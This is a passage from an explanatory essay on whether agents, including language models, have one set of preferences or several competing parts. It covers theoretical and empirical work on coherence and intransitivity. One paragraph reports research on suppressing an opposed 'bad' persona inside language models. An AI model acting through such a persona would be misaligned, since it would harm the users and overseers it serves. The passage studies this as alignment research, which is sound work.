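| Company | 90% | 2% | 8% | −0.458 |
| Simple average | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.417 |
| Multiplication, equal weights | 91.8% | 4.1% | 4.1% | −0.360 |

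Multiplication improves hunger's score from −0.375 to −0.360, and company's score rises by the same amount. An outcome does well under multiplication only if both parts give it a fairly high probability, so the whole puts more probability on the dinner they both favour. Simple averaging leaves each part worse off than it would be alone. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never benefit some parts without harming others, and they compare it to picking one part at random and letting that part decide.

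With only two outcomes, multiplication can't help both parts either, because the whole's probabilities always lie between those of its two parts. If one part gives dinner 90% and the other 60%, the whole ends up in between, which suits the second part but not the first. If they favour different outcomes, the compromise is worse for both. With three or more outcomes, all the parts can gain, as hunger and company do. But Lee and colleagues also prove that for some sets of parts, no choice of weights will benefit every member.

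If all the parts gain from belonging to the whole, they may not keep gaining when the whole changes slightly, but any whole close enough to the original can still be divided into parts that all gain, though these may be slightly different parts. Even when a part gains, the smaller parts within it may not. Owen's family part might benefit from belonging to him while a smaller part of it, such as a wish to sleep late at his parents' house, does worse.

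The model has a serious limitation as an account of drives, because it treats what a part expects as what that part wants. Someone who expects a headache doesn't want one. Lee and colleagues chose this scoring rule because neural networks learn by increasing the probability they give to their training data, so it suits networks better than people. Lee and colleagues also show how to divide any distribution that gives every outcome some chance into as many different parts as we like, so we can't use the model to tell which parts a mind really has.

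They apply the model to language models, which are programs that predict text. They prove that strengthening a friendly persona must also strengthen an opposed one if the overall behaviour changes little enough and no other friendly component loses weight. They also prove that, to a first approximation, drawing out the opposed persona and then suppressing it reduces bad behaviour more than only strengthening the friendly one. But they stress that the model is theoretical and that its personas need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a real network.

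### Could several values become one?

In *Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency* (2025), Richard Ngo suggests treating an agent as a coalition of smaller agents that cooperate, an idea he calls coalitional agency. He doubts that such a coalition would simply add up its members' scores, partly because each member could get its way more often by exaggerating. A coalition that lasts would need rules under which its members do best by being honest. The proposal is a research programme, and nobody has yet shown that brains or neural networks have such rules.

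In *Value systematization* (2023), Ngo also proposed that an agent's values may become simpler as it reflects on them. The agent comes to see its old values as special cases of a broader one, much as physicists came to see Newton's laws as a special case of relativity. Owen might notice that he enjoys cooking for customers and Sunday lunch with his parents for the same reason, and conclude that he values looking after people with food. With this single value in place of the two, he would no longer have weights to keep in balance.

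But the broader value can conflict with the ones it came from. It might lead Owen to leave both the restaurant and his parents to run a hospital kitchen, where more people need feeding. If his career and family parts could foresee this, they would have the same reason to resist the simplification as the book collector has for refusing her treatment. Systematising his values could make Owen's choices more coherent while making his goals less stable.

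The philosopher Bernard Williams argued against this way of thinking about values in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), long before Ngo's essay. He thought that scientists can hope to converge on one theory because the way the world is guides them towards it, and he saw no reason to expect the same in ethics. He also complained that ethical theorists tend to assume we have too many ethical ideas, when our problem is having too few. If Williams is right, Owen didn't discover anything when he reduced two values to one, and he may have lost something he cared about, such as seeing his own parents on Sundays.

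## When is it right to treat the whole as one agent?

Suppose a neighbour writes down everything Owen does for a year. However much his career and family parts conflict, she can describe him as one agent with one goal by giving the exact sequence of things he did a utility of 1 and every other sequence 0. By that measure, Owen never made a mistake. Grace (2021) makes the same point about a creature that just twitches on the ground. It maximises a utility function that gives 1 to whatever twitches it happened to make.

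The AI researcher Rohin Shah used this to question the step from having coherent preferences to pursuing goals in some arguments about AI risk. According to *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, he reasoned that any behaviour maximises some utility function but not all behaviour aims at a goal, so fitting a utility function to a system doesn't show that the system has a goal. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also accepts that every history of behaviour is consistent with coherence.

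The trick depends on letting utility vary with the whole history. But banning this would rule out too much, because a man who enjoys walking can reasonably walk round a lake and end up back at his front door. So we need another way to decide which descriptions are worth having.

### How many selves does a pattern of choices need?

Describing Owen as several selves can be just as empty. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) examines how many rankings it takes to explain a given pattern of choices when the chooser has several rankings and uses one for each choice.

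One of their examples is a diner who orders chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also offers frog's legs. A single ranking of the dishes can't explain this, because a diner who ranks steak above chicken should order steak from both menus. Two rankings can, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. But the diner need not have two selves, because both rankings could come from one wish for a decent dinner if the diner takes frog's legs as a sign that the kitchen can cook a steak properly.

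With three options, two rankings can explain any pattern of choices. Suppose Nina can choose a film, a takeaway or a party. Her choices between pairs go in a circle, and she picks the film when all three are available. The ranking film, takeaway, party and its reverse together explain these choices.

| Options | Nina's choice | Ranking that explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Takeaway or film | Takeaway | Party, takeaway, film |
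| Film or party | Film | Film, takeaway, party |
| Party or takeaway | Party | Party, takeaway, film |
| All three | Film | Film, takeaway, party |

There are 24 possible patterns of choice from these menus. Six fit a single ranking, and the other 18 require two. Nina has three drives, so we can't infer the number of drives from the number of rankings. The first ranking happens to match that of her drive for rest, but the second matches none of her drives' rankings.

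Kalai and colleagues prove that any pattern of choices can be fitted with one fewer ranking than there are options. To construct the rankings, we pick an option that the chooser doesn't take when everything is available and put it second in every ranking, with each of the other options first in one ranking. Kalai and colleagues also prove that the share of patterns that fit fewer rankings shrinks towards zero as the number of options grows. So it would be informative if a person's choices among fifty options fitted two rankings, because hardly any patterns do.

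But this way of counting assumes that one self takes full control of each choice, which fits some contests poorly. Suppose Owen could arrange 10,000 jobs from the best for his career to the best for his family, and always chose the middle one of those on offer. Kalai and colleagues' results imply that explaining his choices would take more than 9,400 rankings. As they point out, it would be more natural to say that he balances two opposed considerations every time.

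*Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* studies selves whose utility functions combine to produce each choice, so their preferences can be balanced against each other. If changing the scale of the utilities doesn't affect the choice, then outside exceptional cases, at most five selves, or "reasons", are needed to explain each "mistake" in a person's choices. A theorist who can add selves for each new mistake can therefore explain almost anyone's choices.

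### Dennett's answer

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett argues that we should treat something as an agent, with beliefs and desires, when doing so lets us predict what we otherwise couldn't, or could predict only with far more work. He gives a lectern in a lecture hall as an example of something that doesn't qualify. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that it won't move, but we could predict that without giving it beliefs or desires.

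Suppose a woman answers the telephone and we hear her ask her husband to pick up some wine, because he is bringing his boss to dinner. We can predict that within an hour or so a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them probably carrying a bottle. Dennett imagines a Martian who could make the same prediction by calculating the movements of all the particles involved. The Martian would be astonished that we could do it with so little information.

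"Real Patterns" (1991) connects this to the length of a description. Data contain a pattern if we can describe them more briefly than by listing them all. The neighbour's utility function for Owen contains his entire year, so it is no shorter than her notes and doesn't predict what he will do in January. If she instead wrote that he wants to run his own kitchen but won't miss Sunday lunch, she would have a short description that applies to new cases, even if it was sometimes wrong.

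Dennett accepts such errors in exchange for a simpler description, and people may reasonably differ over how much error to accept. His test can therefore favour different descriptions for different purposes. Someone who wants to know how much one of the hungry and thirsty mice will eat and drink in a session can treat it as one agent looking after its body. To predict its next lick, she would do better to check which spout it licked last.

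### What happens when we change the parts?

A description may predict familiar behaviour well but fail when something changes. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) therefore ask whether a description also predicts the effects of interventions. They compare a detailed model of several agents with a simpler model that has fewer, using a rule that translates changes in one into changes in the other. A group counts as one agent if the simpler model, with a single goal-directed chooser in the group's place, correctly predicts the effect of any intervention on the members or their surroundings.

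A whole can have a goal that none of its parts has. One example is a learning program with two parts, a critic and an actor. The critic tries to predict the reward for each action, and the actor takes the action with the highest prediction. If going left brings a reward 30% of the time and going right 60%, the critic learns these figures and the actor goes right. If someone then swaps the odds, the critic's predictions change and the actor goes left. Neither part aims at reward, since the critic aims at accuracy and the actor at high predictions. But we can predict both choices by modeling the program as one agent that wants reward.

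Parts can share a goal without forming one agent. Suppose two parts of a mind each score 2 if they both work towards going out, 1 if they both work towards staying in, and 0 if they work towards different outcomes. A single agent would go out. But if both parts are already working towards staying in, neither can gain by changing alone, so they may continue to do so. Jørgensen and colleagues show that this problem disappears if each part chooses as if the other will adapt to it.

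They also address the triviality problem, which is that anything maximises a utility function that gives every outcome the same number. They count an agent as non-trivial only if it behaves differently in at least two situations, which excludes the lectern. They prove that, under certain conditions, a whole can't be a non-trivial agent if none of its parts responds to anything.

### A thousand citizens under three rules

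Jørgensen and colleagues then simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country decides how much to pollute. Its citizens benefit from its own pollution up to a point, and suffer from the world's total. The researchers changed how much individual citizens wanted pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and tested whether a model that treats each country as a single agent could predict the new pollution levels.

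They tried three decision rules. Under a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, citizens report how much they gain or lose from pollution, and the country picks the level with the highest total. Payments between citizens make honest reporting each citizen's best strategy, because each pays for the loss his report causes the others. Ngo hoped to find rules that reward honesty in this way for coalitions of sub-agents. Under median voting, the country ranks the levels that citizens want and picks the middle one. Under a random dictator, it picks a citizen at random and adopts the level that citizen wants.

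An imaginary country with three citizens shows how these rules differ. The citizens want pollution levels of 1, 2 and 6, and they lose equally when the actual level is equally far from the one they want. A tax then reduces the level the third citizen wants from 6 to 3.

| Rule | Before the tax | After the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 3 | 2 |
| Median voting | 2 | 2 |
| Random dictator | 1, 2 or 6 | 1, 2 or 3 |

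In the simulation, the researchers trained a neural network to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in their country's, then tested it on 500 new interventions. They compared its errors with those of a baseline that always predicted the original pollution levels. Treating countries as agents reduced the error by 95.0% under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism and by 88.6% under median voting. Under the random dictator, the error was 9.3% higher than the baseline's.

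The first result is almost guaranteed, because each citizen's utility function has the same form and adding such functions produces another of that form, which the country then maximises. The remaining error came from the network's estimates. Median voting is more interesting, because nobody adds up utility functions, but the median voter still gives the country fairly stable preferences. Under the random dictator, the country's preferences depend on who wins the draw.

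The comparison puts the random dictator rule at a disadvantage, though. No model can predict a single draw well without information about the winner, and the baseline also had large errors under this rule. A fairer test would measure how well each model predicts the range of likely outcomes and their probabilities.

These citizens all care about the same two things in slightly different proportions, whereas drives such as hunger and the desire for company have entirely different aims. The researchers also picked the range of the citizens' preferences by hand, and say that they put simplicity before realism. But the decision rule should matter for minds too. If Nina's choice depends on the sum of her drives' scores, we can predict fairly well what she will do when a large lunch weakens her hunger. If chance determines which drive controls her choice each evening, we would do better to list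 her drives and the odds of each taking control.

### Do people choose as one agent would?

The choices made by May's students suggested that people might have circular preferences, but each student saw each pair only once. The psychologist Amos Tversky ran a more careful test, using five gambles, in "Intransitivity of Preferences" (1969). The first gamble offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each of the others added 1 in 24 to the chance and took 25 cents off the prize, down to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. He showed the chances as shaded parts of a circle, so the difference in chance between neighbouring gambles was hard to see.

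Tversky expected people to choose the bigger prize when two gambles had nearly the same chance of winning, but the better chance when the difference was obvious. If each gamble in a series has a slightly smaller prize and a slightly better chance than the one before, someone who chooses this way prefers each gamble to the next, but the last to the first. Tversky had eight students choose between each pair 20 times, and most showed this pattern. He had picked them from a group of 18 because they showed signs of it in a preliminary session, so the result is weak evidence about how common such cycles are. The cycles also don't require competing drives, because a single chooser who ignores small differences would produce them.

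In "Transitivity of Preferences" (2011), Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober questioned whether results like Tversky's show cyclic preferences. Tversky counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if the student chose it more than half the time. But if someone's ranking changes from one occasion to the next, their majority choices can form a cycle even though none of their rankings is cyclic.

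Suppose that each time Nina makes a choice, one of her three drives, picked at random, decides for her. On each occasion she follows a consistent ranking, but over many evenings she will choose the film over the takeaway, the party over the film, and the takeaway over the party, each two-thirds of the time.

There is a limit to how strong such a cycle can be. Any ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps in a cycle, so the proportions for the three steps can't add up to more than 2 under any mixture of rankings. Nina's total is exactly 2. If she followed each step 90% of the time, the total would be 2.7, and at least some of her preferences would have to be cyclic.

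Using limits of this kind, Regenwetter and colleagues reanalyzed Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals. Many apparent cycles were consistent with transitive preferences. This weakens the evidence for cycles but doesn't support a single utility function, because the rankings can change between choices. It also doesn't show that people have several selves. Five gambles have 120 possible rankings, which can be mixed in many ways. One person who keeps changing his mind about how much a slightly better chance is worth would also look the same as several selves taking turns.

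### Do language models have one set of preferences?

Researchers can ask a language model far more questions than they can ask a student. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The outcomes came from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. The researchers then fitted a utility function that gave each outcome an average value and some random variation.

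The larger the model, the better this function predicted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes produced a cycle. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models' answers matched the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in models as they grow.

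Other studies also find consistent rankings. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single ranking for each topic, which predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting, across seven models and four topics. But it also reports a gap between these rankings and the models' behaviour. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that models rarely choose in cycles between economic options, but treats this as separate from whether they ignore features that shouldn't matter.

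A forced choice can hide a gap in a model's preferences. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could also answer that they had no preference or that it depended on the circumstances. When asked directly about their preferences, they gave one of these answers between 48% and 100% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues treated decisive answers as a sign that preferences were complete, but some of that decisiveness may come from forcing the models to choose.

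Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of answers. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' statements and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. For example, a statement about a drug that eases a disease might have a stronger version in which the drug cures it. If a model prefers the original to some other outcome, it should also prefer the stronger version to that outcome. They had the model choose between each of the seven versions and 30 other statements, and counted how often its probability of choosing the statement never fell as the statement got stronger.

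Without reasoning, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 passed this test in 25% of cases, the middle one in 54% and the largest in 41%. With reasoning, the figures were 58%, 74% and 59%. Reasoning helped at every size, but the largest model wasn't the most coherent. The test is severe, as Ajayi and colleagues admit. They asked about each pair 20 times, and a model failed if it chose a better version even one time fewer than the next version down. Many failures could therefore be small inconsistencies in an otherwise sound ranking.

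### Several rankings inside one model?

Perhaps these models have more than one ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models to compare jokes, people in a moral dilemma, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. In the dilemma, a runaway car must hit someone. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

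The researchers tested whether a single ranking with random errors could produce such results. If so, and if the errors were of the same kind for every option, a model that chose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule too often for chance to explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and order of the questions fixed. A mixture of several rankings often predicted their choices better than a single ranking did.

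This contradicts Mazeika and colleagues less directly than it seems to. Their utility function allows some outcomes to vary more than others, and that alone can break the 80% rule. For example, if A has the highest average utility but varies a lot, it might beat B 63% of the time and C 74% of the time, while B beats C 92% of the time. The three outcomes still have one ranking by average utility, with no cycle. The cycle among the athlete, the executive and the old woman is harder to explain with a single ranking, because the model made each choice in it more often than the reverse. Chawla and colleagues also studied fairly small models, and the 1% figure applies only to the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested.

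Chawla and colleagues describe a model as a "parliament of thoughts", and suggest that it absorbs conflicting values from the millions of people who wrote its training text. Their results on factual questions make this less convincing. For two of the models, explaining their answers about city populations took the equivalent of about three rankings. A city's population doesn't depend on anyone's values, so these rankings probably reflect different guesses or ways of guessing. The rankings behind the moral choices might be no more like drives than these are. Chawla and colleagues say they mean only that models behave as if they had several rankings, and make no claim about what happens inside them.

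Mazeika and colleagues found that they could predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity, and that these predictions improved in larger models. This is some evidence that the model represents how much it favours an outcome, rather than only behaving as if it did. But as with the value signals in people's brains, the signal could combine contributions from several competing parts. To show that a ranking belongs to a real part, researchers would need to find and strengthen something in the model, as a laser strengthened the mice's thirst, and check that the model's choices moved towards that ranking.
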